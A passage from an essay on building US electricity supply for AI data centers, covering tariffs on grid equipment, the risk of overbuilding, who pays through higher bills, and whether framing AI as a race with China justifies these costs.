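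Supporters of tariffs can fairly answer that nobody will build those plants without some protection from cheaper imports. A tariff announced now but starting when the plants open would give investors much of that protection without taxing buyers who have no domestic alternative. The temporary 15% rate is a cautious step in this direction. Batteries are a more encouraging case, because tax credits helped build domestic factories while tariffs made Chinese systems more expensive. The Coalition for a Prosperous America reports that some utilities now prefer American systems.

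### If demand falls before the factories open

Manufacturers remember earlier booms that ended soon after they expanded, and today's forecasts are also uncertain. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that requests for grid connections are nine times the demand it forecasts for 2030, since many are speculative. After the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large data centers to pay for most of the power they reserve, requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 5.6. A manufacturer that had planned a factory around the original requests would have built far too much capacity.

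McKinsey still thinks the United States is more likely to build too little power than too much. It counts about 40 gigawatts of spare capacity from plants that can run on demand and 100 gigawatts of committed new plants, then subtracts the 50 to 75 gigawatts of old plants likely to close by 2030. That leaves 65 to 90 gigawatts to meet about 120 gigawatts of new demand:

120 − 90 = 30 GW, or 120 − 65 = 55 GW

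If demand for AI was lower than expected, other customers could use the new plants, whereas much of the fiber-optic cable that companies laid around 2000 had no other use.

This argument is good for power plants that serve the whole grid, but weaker for a substation or gas plant next to an unfinished campus, which may have no other customer nearby. It is also weaker for equipment makers, because a factory needs new orders every year, and a grid that already has enough transformers needs only replacements. McKinsey expects data center growth to slow after 2030 in all its scenarios, and Siemens Energy's large Indian plant is due to open between 2030 and 2032.

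Developers dropped only 1.5 of the 51.6 gigawatts of fossil fuel plants they were planning at the start of 2025, according to *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund. This could mean that demand is solid, or that developers don't yet want to give up their places in the queue for scarce turbines.

### Who pays for the race

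Other electricity users already bear some of the cost. RMI reports that cables for power lines have doubled in price since 2019, and that spending on the grid has contributed to higher household bills. Data centers are only one cause, since utilities also have to replace old and storm-damaged equipment. Their effect is easier to see in PJM, which holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 auction's cost to existing and expected data centers. Terms like AEP Ohio's can shift some of these costs back to the companies that cause them, but households still pay more when data centers bid up the price of transformers and power.

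Describing AI development as a race with China makes such costs easier to defend. OpenAI wants faster approval for power plants, equipment makers want subsidies, and the Coalition for a Prosperous America wants tariffs, and all of them can cite competition with China as a reason. But China built most of its power plants for factories, homes and electric vehicles. The United States could double its electricity supply and still trail China in total generation while staying far ahead in AI chips.

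Anthropic warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line that may not exist, and that close competition could push companies to release models before testing them properly. It concludes that the United States should widen its lead, which would give American companies more time for safety work. This could work if the companies used the time that way. But China is likely to respond to a growing gap, and it could do so by developing chips faster or placing new limits on the materials and equipment American builders still buy from it.
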